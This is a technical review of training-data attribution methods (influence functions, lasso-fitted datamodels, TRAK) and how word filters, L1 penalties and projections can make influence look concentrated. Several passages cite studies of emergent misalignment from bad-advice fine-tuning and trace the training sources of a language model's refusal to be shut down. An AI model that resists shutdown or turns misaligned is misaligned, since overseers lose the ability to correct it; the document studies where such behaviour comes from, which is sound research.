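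This remains a conjecture, since neither paper measured a filter's recall at several model sizes. Their scoring methods also differ. TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, which keeps long, irrelevant passages from ranking highest. Grosse and colleagues don't rescale gradients. The convergence for facts is also far from complete. Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and, according to a summary by Sindlinger and colleagues, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

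### The same knowledge in different words

How much a filter misses can also depend on the question's wording. To test this, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then trained nine existing models further on the articles and variants of them. Because the content was invented, they knew which article each correct answer came from. They asked every question in a plain form and in four altered forms, such as inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text.

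The researchers then used eleven standard search methods to look for the source. The table shows the percentage of cases where a correct source was in the first ten results, averaged over the nine models. It uses the best of the eleven methods for each model and form of question. The last column instead shows results for a ranking model that the researchers trained for the task, partly on decoy articles that kept a source's topic and style but lacked the facts needed for the answer.

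| Form of the question | Best of eleven search methods | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Content words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The search methods' recall fell from 55.7 percent on plain questions to 12.0 percent on indirect ones, although the models and the articles were the same. Part of the drop may have come from the models answering indirect questions less clearly or less correctly, which would explain why the trained ranking model also did badly on them.

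The benchmark tests whether a method can find the article that supports an answer, so it doesn't measure influence directly. It also provides little evidence about BM25, which was not among the eleven methods tested. The only word-based method was MinHash, which estimates how much two whole texts overlap. MinHash found almost nothing for the two largest models even with plain questions, probably because a one-line answer overlaps very little with a full article, even if they share many rare words. BM25 gives extra weight to rare words, so it could have done much better.

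### Queries about behaviour

For behaviours, the closest comparisons come from fine-tuning data, which is small enough to scan completely. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) scored all 3.8 million examples in the fine-tuning data of a 70-billion-parameter model. Once they had stored about 1.4 terabytes of compressed gradients, scoring every example against 1,000 queries took 14 minutes. A study of fine-tuning data on that scale no longer needs a prefilter, though *LoRIF* leaves full pretraining corpora to future work.

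They also compared influence with similarity of internal representations, which the nearest-neighbour filter in *FASTIF* relies on. The queries were a 7 billion parameter model's own responses to 1,000 varied prompts. In the tail-patch test, the examples with the highest influence scores raised the probability of a response about seven times as much as the most similar examples did (0.99 against 0.14 percent). The earlier caveats about this test also apply here, but the result makes it doubtful that a response's nearest neighbours include most of the training examples that shaped it.

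A classifier that judges content can also miss examples that influence a behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in models trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. After this training, about 45 percent of a model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the 20 percent of examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change this rate. The rate fell to about 40 percent when they instead removed the 20 percent with the highest influence scores.

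Using that classifier as a prefilter, and computing influence scores only for the examples it rated most harmful, could therefore leave out many of the most influential ones. Its ratings were still informative when the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data. They helped predict which tenths would cause more misalignment, though mostly less well than influence scores did. The researchers also note that the classifier's designers had not calibrated it to rank examples that are all harmful.

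There is less evidence for behaviours that come from pretraining, such as the refusal to be shut down. Grosse and colleagues searched for the sources of that refusal with and without their word filter, and the top results differed, but they don't report how many of the unfiltered top sequences the filter would have kept. Scans like theirs could provide that number with little extra compute, because the sequences' influence is already known and only their word-overlap scores need to be computed.

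## How does an L1 penalty turn diffuse influence into a short list?

A study that estimates influence by retraining needs no prefilter, because each training example is present in some runs and absent from others, so every example gets a weight. Influence can still look concentrated if the researchers fit those weights with an L1 penalty, which adds a term proportional to the sum of the absolute weights to the regression's loss. A regression with this penalty (the lasso) sets many weights to exactly zero, even when every example has some influence. The number of nonzero weights depends on the size of the penalty and on how many models the researchers trained.

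### The regression behind a datamodel

A linear datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's output from the examples in its training set. Ilyas and colleagues fitted such regressions to their image classifiers. Suppose m models are each trained on a random subset that contains a fraction a of the d examples. For a single test example, fᵢ is the output of model i, and the inclusion indicator xᵢⱼ is 1 if example j was in subset i and 0 otherwise.

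The researchers choose the weights w that minimise

(1/m) Σᵢ (w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ − fᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first part is the average squared error of the predictions, and the second is the L1 penalty, whose strength the researchers set with λ. They call the penalty a "sparsity prior", meaning an assumption built into the fit, and justify it by saying that a prediction probably doesn't depend on every training example.

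### Why small weights become zero

In most regressions, the columns of data are correlated, so the effect of a penalty on one weight depends on all the other weights. Here the researchers choose the subsets at random, so the columns are almost uncorrelated and the problem splits into d small ones.

Subtracting a from every indicator gives each column a mean of zero and a variance of a(1 − a). If every example enters a subset independently, the covariance between any two columns is zero. Ilyas and colleagues fix the size of the subsets, which makes one example slightly less likely to be present when another is, but with 50,000 examples the correlation is only −1/49,999.

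With a large number of models, the objective becomes

constant + Σⱼ [ a(1 − a)(wⱼ − bⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ| ].

Here bⱼ is the weight that ordinary least squares would give, which is the average output with example j minus the average output without it. Each bracket contains only one weight, so we can minimise each on its own. Take a positive b. For w above zero, the slope of the bracket is 2a(1 − a)(w − b) + λ, which is zero at

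w = b − λ / (2a(1 − a)).

If b is smaller than the amount subtracted, the slope is positive everywhere above zero, so the minimum is at w = 0. Negative weights behave the same way with the signs reversed. This operation, called soft-thresholding, moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets any weight smaller than that amount to zero. That amount, the threshold, is 2λ when each subset holds half of the data and about 5.6λ when each holds a tenth.

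Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, proved this result for independent inclusion and an unlimited number of trained models. They also solved the case of a ridge penalty, which charges λ times the sum of the squared weights. Its solution is

w = b / (1 + λ / (a(1 − a))),

so ridge divides every weight by the same number and sets none to zero. The difference comes from what each penalty charges for a very small weight. Increasing a weight slightly from zero costs λ per unit under L1, and an example with too little effect on the fit can't repay that. Under ridge the cost per unit is 2λw, which vanishes as w approaches zero, so even a tiny effect earns a tiny weight.

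The table shows the effect of both penalties on four least-squares weights when each subset contains half of the data. For L1, λ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.02. For ridge, λ is 0.25, which halves every weight.

| Example | Least squares | L1 | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.0300 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0150 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| **Share held by example 1** | **55%** | **80%** | **55%** |

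Ridge leaves the shares unchanged, but L1 increases the strongest example's share. This is partly because two other examples drop out and partly because subtracting 0.02 removes a third of the largest weight but two-thirds of the second largest. The penalty therefore affects claims about the strongest example's share as well as claims about how few examples have influence.

### With a limited number of models

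Real studies train a finite number of models, so each least-squares weight is the true weight plus noise. If the output varies between runs with standard deviation σ and each subset holds half of the data, the standard error of a weight is about 2σ/√m, where m is the number of models. Halving that error takes four times as many models.

Soft-thresholding still describes the lasso well in this setting. *The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) studies regressions whose columns contain independent Gaussian numbers, with the numbers of observations and variables growing in proportion. It proves that the lasso weights have the same distribution as the true weights after adding Gaussian noise and then soft-thresholding. The noise is somewhat larger than the usual standard error because errors in all the other weights add to it.

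Inclusion indicators are zeros and ones, so this theorem doesn't cover them directly. *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions* (Han and Shen, 2022) extends the result to non-Gaussian columns with independent entries, and also covers the number of non-zero weights. The paper also gives an example of uncorrelated but dependent data for which this kind of extension fails. Fixing the subset size makes the indicators dependent, but only very slightly, so the approximation is probably good.

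### A case in which all 50,000 examples matter

Suppose that each of 50,000 training images influences a prediction, and that the true weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Influence is diffuse here because the strongest 1 percent of the images hold only 3.6 percent of the total absolute influence. Suppose also that the researchers have trained enough models to bring the standard error of each estimate down to s. The estimates vary with both the true weights and the estimation error, so their standard deviation is √2 × s, or about 1.41s.

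A cautious researcher might set the threshold at √(2 ln 50,000) = 4.65 standard errors. If no image had any influence, noise would produce a non-zero weight in only about one fit in six. In our case, an estimate stays non-zero if it is more than 4.65/1.41 = 3.29 of its own standard deviations from zero. The probability of this is 0.1 percent, so about 50 of the 50,000 images keep a non-zero weight.

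The fitted datamodel attributes all of the influence to these 50 images, although they actually hold about 0.3 percent of it. The other 49,950 images, which get zero weight in the fit, hold the rest. The 50 aren't a random selection, since their true weights average about 2.5s in size, three times the average for all images.

The next table changes the threshold and the number of models but keeps the true weights the same. In the last two rows, the threshold is set at 4.65 standard errors, so it falls as the standard error falls.

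| Models trained | Threshold | Non-zero weights | Share of true influence they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 4.65s | about 50 | 0.3% |
| m | 2s | about 7,900 | 26% |
| 4m | 2.33s | about 1,900 | 10% |
| 16m | 1.16s | about 13,000 | 51% |

Lowering the threshold raises the count from 50 images to 7,900, and using four times as many models raises it to 1,900. The dependence on the training data is the same in every row, so the count differs only because of the penalty and the budget. A long list isn't proof of diffuse influence either, because at a threshold of two standard errors, about 2,300 images would keep a non-zero weight even if none had any influence.

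### The limit set by the number of models

Training fewer models than there are examples also limits the length of the list. Each trained model supplies one observation, and the lasso generally returns no more non-zero weights than there are observations.

Any set of more than m columns, each with m entries, is linearly dependent. If a solution gives non-zero weight to every column in such a set, we can shift weight among them until one weight reaches zero, without changing the predictions or the total penalty. Repeating this leaves at most m non-zero weights. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, reviews the proof and points out that other papers have misquoted the result, which guarantees only that some solution has at most m non-zero weights. Any other solutions may have more.

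A regression with an L1 penalty can have more than one solution when the data are discrete, as inclusion indicators are. In an artificial example with five observations and ten variables, Tibshirani ran two algorithms on the same data with the same penalty. One gave non-zero weights to four variables and the other to three of those four, and the fits were equally good. The choice of software may therefore affect which examples appear on a list of influences.

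The limit doesn't affect the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which used six times as many models as training images. But they also fitted datamodels with as few as 10,000 models. With that many, a solution within the limit has at least 40,000 zeros among its 50,000 weights, even if every training image has some influence.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, deliberately use fewer models than examples. In one experiment they looked for 20 planted images among 49,970 using about 2,500 models, so at most 5 percent of the weights could differ from zero. The limit would be much tighter for language models. With a corpus of 365 million examples, the size Chang and colleagues searched, even 300,000 training runs would leave more than 99.9 percent of the weights at zero.

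### What happens to near-duplicates

A datamodel's columns record only which randomly drawn subsets each document was in. Whether one copy of a document is in a subset barely predicts whether another copy is, so their columns are nearly uncorrelated even if the texts are identical. In ordinary regressions, the columns contain measured properties, and when similar variables are correlated, the lasso can keep one and drop the rest. This effect doesn't explain a datamodel's short lists, because near-duplicate documents don't have strongly correlated columns.

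Like leave-one-out scores, an L1 penalty has a problem with duplicates because each copy has little effect of its own. Suppose an output rises by 1.00 if the training subset contains at least one of ten copies of a passage, and further copies add nothing. A given copy then matters only when the other nine are absent. If each subset contains half of the data, this happens with probability 1/512, so each copy has a true weight of about 0.002. An L1 threshold of 0.02 sets all ten weights to zero, and the passage disappears from the datamodel even though removing every copy would lower the output by 1.00.

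With a tenth of the data in each subset, the other nine copies are all absent 39 percent of the time, so each copy has a weight of 0.39. All ten weights would exceed any of the thresholds considered so far. Ilyas and colleagues saw this pattern in real images. For one test image, the datamodel built from 10 percent subsets gave its largest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel built from 50 percent subsets did not identify. They suggest that small subsets are better for revealing the influence of large groups, and large subsets are better for revealing the influence of small groups.

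Even without the penalty, least squares would give the ten copies a combined weight of only 0.02 in the example with half of the data, although their joint effect is 1.00. Saunshi and colleagues show that the error remaining in the best linear fit comes entirely from interactions between examples. The copies interact because each one matters only if the others are absent.

Lin and colleagues found similar redundancy when they planted 50 altered images in CIFAR-10 to cause a specific mistake. Removing up to half of the training data at random had no effect on the mistake, so adding any one image to a nearly full training set had close to zero effect. The planted images made a difference only in subsets with about 10 to 50 percent of the data. Lin and colleagues therefore average each example's effect over subsets of many sizes.

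### What cross-validation chooses

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means trying many values and keeping the one that best predicts the outputs of models left out of the fit. Ilyas and colleagues held back 50,000 trained models and, for the CIFAR-10 test images, tried 100 values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.01, choosing separately for each image. The sparsity of the weights therefore depends partly on the data.

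But every candidate was an L1 fit, so the procedure finds the best amount of L1 penalty and doesn't test whether a dense set of weights would predict better. Ilyas and colleagues also found that fits with no penalty did well on the subsets used for fitting and poorly on new ones. That shows the weights need some kind of shrinkage, which a ridge penalty also provides.

The case of 50,000 influential images shows how misleading this can be. When the true weights are normally distributed and none is zero, the threshold that minimizes expected error depends on how large those weights are compared with the standard error of the estimates. The last two columns of the table give the reduction in squared error compared with setting every weight to zero.

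| Standard deviation of true weights, in standard errors | Best L1 threshold, in standard errors | Non-zero weights | Error reduction, best L1 fit | Error reduction, best ridge fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.87 | about 27,000 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | about 4,800 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | about 100 | 0.05% | 8% |

All 50,000 images matter in every row. In the first row, the best L1 fit sets 23,000 of them to zero. In the last row, it keeps only about 100, because most of the individual effects are too small to distinguish from noise. The gain there is so slight that chance would largely determine whether cross-validation kept 100 images, 20 or none. Ridge predicts better in all three rows, but a researcher who tried only L1 fits would not know that.

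Cross-validation carries some information. A researcher who knew that the standard error was small compared with typical weights could treat a short list as evidence against diffuse influence of the kind in the first row. Without that knowledge, a short list may only mean that the estimates were noisy. A fairer comparison would also include dense fits.

The choice of λ also depends partly on the researcher's preference. When Lin and colleagues used cross-validation, they chose a λ larger than the one with the lowest error, but with an error within one standard error of that minimum, explicitly to favour sparse weights and reduce false positives. That is sensible when searching for planted images, where a false positive is a serious mistake, but it makes the number of non-zero weights an even worse measure of how many examples matter.

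### When the truth is sparse

The best argument for the L1 penalty is that it works very well when few examples matter. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* studies regressions with random Gaussian data in which most true weights are zero. It proves that, under certain conditions on the correlations between variables, a sharp boundary separates cases where the L1 penalty finds the right non-zero weights from cases where it fails. The boundary depends on the numbers of observations, variables and truly non-zero weights.

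Lin and colleagues use related theory to justify training so few models. If k of N examples have an effect, they show that the lasso can estimate all the effects accurately with a number of models proportional to k log N. With 50 influential examples out of 50,000, k log N is about 540. If all 50,000 are influential, it is about 540,000, more than ten times the number of examples. The saving comes entirely from the assumption that k is small. (They also prove a version for cases in which a few examples account for nearly all of the effect and the rest have small ones.)

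The method worked as intended in their search for the 20 planted images. They combined the lasso with a check against false discoveries, which adds dummy variables that can't affect the output and compares the real weights with the dummies' weights. Averaged over several mistaken predictions, 95 percent of the images the method selected were planted, and it found 59 percent of the planted images. A ridge fit couldn't have estimated 49,970 weights with much precision from 2,500 models. A penalty that favours short lists is a strength for this task because the researchers had planted only a few images.

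For an ordinary prediction, nobody knows whether a sparse model is approximately true. *Trimmed Conformal Prediction for High-Dimensional Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about the lasso in general. The lasso's accuracy guarantees hold when the sparse model is at least approximately true, but "in practice we cannot know whether we are in such a setting". The paper therefore builds prediction intervals that remain valid even if the sparse model is wrong. Such intervals would be valid for a datamodel's predictions, but they wouldn't show whether the examples with zero weights really had no influence.

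Lin and colleagues expect sparsity to hold for corrupted data, which usually affects a small part of a training set, and for predictions about unusual inputs, for which only a few training examples may be relevant. A language model's refusal to be shut down fits neither case well, since stories and arguments about self-preservation are common in ordinary text. If thousands of these texts each contributed a little, an L1 fit with a realistic number of training runs would still return a short list.

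## Is the sparsity of datamodels a finding or an assumption?

The sparsity of datamodels is partly a finding and partly an assumption. It began as an assumption in the datamodel literature, and later work cited it as a finding. The original experiments give good evidence that a few training images have unusually large weights, but they don't show that the other images have no influence.

### From expectation to citation

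Ilyas and colleagues introduced their "sparsity prior" in 2022 as an expectation about the weights. Later in the same paper, they describe the fitted weights as "high-dimensional and sparse", although the L1 penalty would have produced many zero weights in any case.

A year later, Park and colleagues cited this work in their paper on TRAK, a gradient-based method. They explained that they added soft-thresholding to TRAK because the earlier researchers "find that for neural networks attribution scores are often sparse". *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) described the same step as resting on "the assumption that only a small subset of training points" matters.

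Whether scores are sparse also depends on the method. An influence function computes each score by multiplying long lists of numbers together, and the score is almost never exactly zero. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* lists low sparsity among the shortcomings of current attribution methods.

### What the regularization experiment shows

Ilyas and colleagues tested how much the penalty improves predictions for models trained on new random halves of CIFAR-10. A regression with no penalty, fitted to 300,000 trained models, predicted worse than one fitted to only 10,000 with the best penalty.

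This is a large effect, but it shows the value of regularization in general. Least squares estimates each of the 50,000 weights with some error, and the errors add up. If the columns are uncorrelated, its squared prediction error is about 1/(1 − d/m) times the lowest any linear fit could achieve, where d is the number of weights and m is the number of models. Here that is 1/(1 − 50,000/300,000) = 1.2, so the error is about 20 percent higher. Any penalty that shrinks the weights, including ridge, could reduce this excess.

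The smallest L1 penalty the researchers tried was weak enough for the regression to keep nearly all the weights. It corresponds to a threshold of 0.0002, far below the standard error of a weight (about 0.006, judging by the prediction errors in the paper). But an L1 fit that keeps nearly every weight also barely shrinks them, so it predicts badly for the same reason as least squares. Its poor predictions are therefore little evidence about how well a fit would predict if it kept every weight and shrank them all.

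### An indirect comparison with ridge

The paper reports no ridge fit, but another of its experiments lets us estimate how well one would do. Ilyas and colleagues compared the lasso with the simplest dense estimate, the difference between the average outputs of models trained with and without each image. Both used 100,000 models. The last row of the table is estimated from their figures.

| Method | Rank correlation with actual outputs | Squared error |
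|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.213 | 2.05 |
| Lasso | 0.320 | 1.38 |
| Best ridge fit (estimated) | about 0.22 | about 1.47 |

To get this estimate, let h be the fraction of the variation in the output that the best linear fit could explain. Errors in the 50,000 weights add variation to the predictions, and the correlation for the difference of averages is approximately

correlation = h / √(h + d/m).

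With d/m = 0.5, a correlation of 0.213 implies that h is about 0.175. Randomness in training and interactions between images account for the rest of the variation. Together with the lasso's correlation, this value of h implies that the difference of averages should have 1.48 times the lasso's squared error, which matches the ratio of the reported errors.

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change a correlation, so proportional shrinkage would leave it at 0.213. A full ridge fit also corrects for chance correlations between the columns, but under standard ridge theory this would raise the correlation to only about 0.22. The lasso explains about 10 percent of the variation in outputs, roughly twice as much as ridge could.

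This is the best evidence in the paper for concentrated influence. If the true weights followed a normal distribution, as in the case where all 50,000 images matter, the lasso could not beat a well-tuned ridge fit. Some images must therefore have much larger weights than a normal distribution would produce. The estimate is rough because it uses averages over 10,000 test images that vary in predictability, but the gap between 0.22 and 0.32 is wide.

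By the same estimate, the comparison between 300,000 and 10,000 models proves little. A fit that gave every image a weight of zero would always predict the average output, and its squared error would be about 21 percent above the minimum. Least squares with 300,000 models is about 20 percent above the minimum, so the penalized fit with 10,000 models only had to predict slightly better than a constant to beat it.

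Even the lasso's lead over ridge doesn't show what share of the influence the large weights account for. The variation that a group of images explains depends on their squared weights, while their share of total influence depends on their absolute weights. Suppose 100 images have a weight of 0.10 each and the other 49,900 have 0.002. The 100 images explain 83 percent of the variation due to the choice of training images but account for only 9 percent of the influence. A fit that kept only those 100 images would predict well but miss most of the influence.

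### TRAK's fixed number of non-zero scores

Park and colleagues evaluate attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They train models on 100 random halves of the training data and add up the attribution scores of the examples in each half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs, averaged over many test examples.

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers adjust the soft threshold for each test image so that the same number of scores, k, is non-zero for every image. They chose k for CIFAR-10 by cross-validation. For ImageNet, they set k to 1,000 because the average category has about 1,300 training images. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in total, so fewer than 0.1 percent of the scores for each test image are non-zero, and counting those scores would only recover the k that the researchers chose.

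A fixed count also hides differences between predictions. The prediction for a typical airplane photo may depend on hundreds of similar training photos, and the prediction for an unusual one on only a few, but both would get the same number of non-zero scores.

Thresholding improved the predictions for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but didn't help on the other two tasks, CIFAR-2 (only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10) and QNLI (in which a language model judges whether a sentence answers a question). Park and colleagues suggest that a prediction depends on fewer examples when there are more categories to choose from.

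The argument for thresholding is partly circular, since a penalty made one set of weights sparse and that sparsity then served as a reason to make other scores sparse. But the gains on two tasks are still evidence, because the researchers measured them on models they hadn't used to compute the scores. If the true influences and the errors in the scores both followed normal distributions, with errors of similar size for every example, the raw scores would already be proportional to the best estimates, and thresholding would make the rank correlation worse. It improved the correlation instead, which suggests that a few examples do have unusually large influence on these tasks.

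On CIFAR-2 and QNLI, influence may be more diffuse, or the scores may have contained too little noise for thresholding to help. The explanation based on the number of categories fits all four tasks, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and QNLI is the only one that involves text. TRAK achieved its highest linear datamodeling score on QNLI (0.416, against 0.271 for CIFAR-10 and 0.188 for ImageNet), so its attribution scores can predict well without being sparse.

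### How the size of the training subsets changes the list

Groups of similar images raise the same problem as duplicated passages. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photo of a plane against a blue sky. Any large subset of the training data contains many similar photos, so no single photo gets much weight, even though the group matters a lot.

Suppose that 200 training photos resemble the plane, and that the output rises by 1.00 if the training subset contains at least 20 of them. Any one of these photos then changes the output only if the subset contains exactly 19 of the other 199.

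| Training images in each subset | Chance that a given photo matters | Weight of each of the 200 photos |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.003% | 0.00003 |
| 50% | practically zero | practically zero |

A datamodel built from 10 percent subsets would list 200 influential photos, and one built from half-size subsets would list none of them.

The opposite problem arises for an unusual photo that the classifier gets right only because of two or three training images. Small subsets rarely contain those images, so they are easier to identify with large subsets.

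Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation with 125 data points and 150 features, each present in 10 to 50 percent of the points. The points that share a feature form a group, and a point can belong to many groups. The researchers fitted a linear regression to each of a million random subsets, used the results to estimate datamodels, and then compared the predicted and actual effects of removing each group. Datamodels built from larger subsets were better at predicting the effects of small groups, and those built from smaller subsets were better for large groups. These datamodels had no L1 penalty, so the pattern comes from the subset size alone.

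For CIFAR-10, datamodels built from larger subsets also had fewer non-zero weights. (The paper says that "sparsity decreases" with subset size, but its explanation makes sense only if this refers to the number of non-zero weights.) Part of the difference may arise because weights were estimated more precisely for the smaller subsets, so more small weights could survive the penalty. The researchers trained 1.5 million models on 10 percent subsets and 300,000 on 50 percent subsets. If outputs varied equally in both cases, the standard errors would be about a quarter smaller for the 10 percent subsets.

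Training on a subset of any size does not reproduce training on the full dataset. The classifiers reached 93 percent accuracy when trained on all of CIFAR-10, 90 percent on half of it and 72 percent on a tenth. Experiments with small subsets therefore measure influence on a noticeably weaker classifier.

### Methods that depend on sparsity

When there are fewer trained models than training examples, the models' outputs alone can't determine the weights. Suppose there are three documents, A, B and C. A model trained on A and B has an output 2.00 above the baseline, and so does a model trained on B and C. Both outputs fit perfectly if B has a weight of 2.00 and the others have zero, or if each document has a weight of 1.00. The absolute weights add up to 2.00 in the first case and 3.00 in the second, so an L1 penalty selects the first, where only B matters.

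Lin and colleagues rely on this preference to estimate the average marginal effect (AME), which is each example's effect averaged over subsets of many sizes. They assume that few examples have a non-zero effect, and call this a "strong sparsity assumption".

With k planted examples (or groups of examples) among N, they trained between 8 and 48 times k · log₂N models. They could choose that number because they had planted the examples themselves and so knew k. For an ordinary prediction, nobody knows how many examples matter, and a researcher who guesses 20 when the true number is 20,000 will train far too few models to discover the mistake.

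In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used a small set of handwritten digits to estimate each example's Shapley value, a version of the average marginal effect that gives every subset size equal weight. Their method, which assumes sparsity, was the most accurate when they trained few models. With more than 50 models per training example, it was slightly less accurate than KernelSHAP, a regression method that doesn't assume sparsity. They think the likely reason is that the true values were only approximately sparse. They point out that few people have the compute for so many training runs, which is a fair defence of the method. But at realistic budgets, the accuracy of the estimates then depends on an assumption that the data are too limited to test.

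Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *STRIDE*, which is designed to scale to large models. They avoid retraining a model on many subsets by learning small adjustments to its internal activations that imitate the effect of retraining. A regularized regression then divides the effect of each subset among its examples. They treat this as a compressive sensing problem, which involves reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknown values. This is possible when most of the values are zero or close to it.

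In its experiments, *STRIDE* was better than earlier methods at identifying influential examples and detecting data leakage (test material in the training data). Leakage suits a sparse method because only a few documents are responsible, so this success is weak evidence that the method would recognise influence spread across many documents.

### What TRAK's approximations do to shares

Gradient-based scores have a further problem, because their approximations affect strong and weak influences differently. TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation, compresses the gradients with a random projection and uses a shortcut formula to estimate the effect of leaving out each example. Tong and colleagues analysed the error from each step for models with fewer parameters than training examples. They considered two extreme cases, a query identical to a training example and a query unrelated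 to all of them.

The shortcut formula adds very little error, but in both cases the linear approximation can add an error as large as the influence itself. A matching example still scores much higher than unrelated ones, so TRAK can find highly influential examples even though it gets the size of their influence wrong.

The random projection can destroy this separation. If it compresses d parameters to k numbers, a matching example's score shrinks roughly in proportion to k/d, while unrelated examples' scores shrink only in proportion to √(k/d). With k/d = 1/100, the matching example's score falls by a factor of 100 and the unrelated scores by a factor of 10.

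Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated classifier with 200 parameters. They compared one of the weakest matching examples (at the 5th percentile) with one of the strongest unrelated examples (at the 95th).

| Measure of influence | Weak matching example relative to strong unrelated example |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Linear approximation | 1.49 |
| TRAK, projected to 150 numbers | 1.42 |
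| TRAK, projected to 100 numbers | 1.11 |
| TRAK, projected to 50 numbers | 0.89 |
| TRAK, projected to 20 numbers | 0.42 |

Once the ratio falls below 1, some unrelated examples outrank some matching ones. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples. Park and colleagues found that increasing the projection dimension k raised TRAK's linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-2 up to a point, then lowered it. They suggest that a smaller projection also acts as regularization. The best k was larger when they averaged over more trained models, and Tong and colleagues show that averaging can also preserve the separation with smaller projections.

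These scaling rules affect any shares calculated from the scores. Suppose 100 examples have a true influence of 1.00 each and another 9,900 have 0.01 each, so the strong examples hold about half of the total. The table applies the two rules to these values, treating the strong examples as matches and the weak ones as unrelated. The last column shows the result of soft-thresholding at the weak score.

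| Size of projection | Strong score | Weak score | Share held by strong examples | Share after soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.00 | 0.01 | 50% | 100% |
| A quarter of the parameters | 0.25 | 0.005 | 34% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 9% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1% | no scores left |

The projection makes influence look more diffuse than it is, and thresholding makes it look completely concentrated. The same model, training data and attribution method can produce a share of 9 percent or 100 percent. Tong and colleagues note that soft-thresholding can sharpen the separation between strong and weak examples but doesn't preserve the exact size or ranking of their influence. TRAK scores can therefore help identify influential examples, but they can't reliably measure how much of the total influence those examples account for.

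## What can the top of a ranking say about the whole distribution?

The top of a ranking shows how quickly scores fall among the highest-ranked documents, but not what share of the total influence those documents have, because that share also depends on the millions of scores further down. Researchers who score every document, with no word filter or L1 penalty, can therefore still make influence look concentrated if they publish only the top k scores.

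Suppose researchers score 5 million documents, half of the scores are positive, and they publish the top 500. If the scores are scaled so that the 500th is 1, and the score at rank r is (500/r)^0.36, the first document scores 9.4 and the 500 scores add up to about 770. Each of the other 2,499,500 positive documents scores between 0 and 1, but the list doesn't show where in that range most of them lie.

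| Average score of the other positive documents | Their total | Share of positive influence held by the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 25,000 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 24% |
| 0.0001 | 250 | 76% |

The published list is the same in all four rows.

### Power laws from an unfiltered scan

To analyse sparsity, Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million sequences without the word filter, using query batching to share the gradient computation. For each query, they took the 500 highest scores, or 0.01 percent of the scan, and tested which curve best described how the scores thin out towards the top. They tried six standard forms, including the exponential, and found that a power law fitted most queries better.

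In a power law, the number of sequences above a given score falls by the same factor each time the score doubles. If 400 sequences score above 0.01 and 100 above 0.02, then about 25 score above 0.04. In a normal distribution, the factor grows with each doubling, so extremely high scores practically never occur. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare as slowly as a power law's.

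The steepness of a power law depends on its exponent, α, and Grosse and colleagues use two conventions for it. They print the cumulative distribution function, the fraction of tail scores below x, as

F(x) = 1 − (x/x_min)^(−α),

where x_min is the score at which the tail begins. Under this formula, the nth moment (the average of the nth power of the scores) is infinite when α is n or less. But they write that it is infinite when α is less than n + 1. That is the rule if α is the exponent of the probability density, in which case the fraction of scores above x falls as x^(−(α − 1)).

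The difference matters for their main examples. They report exponents of 2.28 for the shutdown query, 2.1 for a query about producing paperclips and 2.57 for the completion "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", and they conclude that the standard deviation is infinite for all three. In practice, this means that the measured standard deviation tends to keep growing as the scan gets larger. With the printed formula, all three standard deviations would be finite. The density convention is probably the intended one, since it agrees with everything they write about moments.

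If we read the exponent using the density convention, the score at rank r in the shutdown query falls roughly as r^(−0.78), and the top 10 sequences account for about 26 percent of the total score of the 500. With the printed formula, the score falls as r^(−0.44) and the top 10 account for about 10 percent. If all 500 scores were equal, the top 10 would account for 2 percent.

In an appendix, Grosse and colleagues test whether each query's scores could plausibly have come from the fitted power law. The test rejects the power law for two of the eight queries, including the water query, and a third is right at the threshold. The claim of an infinite standard deviation is therefore poorly supported for the water query.

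### Comparison with thin-tailed distributions

The power laws describe only the top 0.01 percent of the scan. For a broader measure, Grosse and colleagues summed all the positive scores for each query on their 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of this total, depending on the query.

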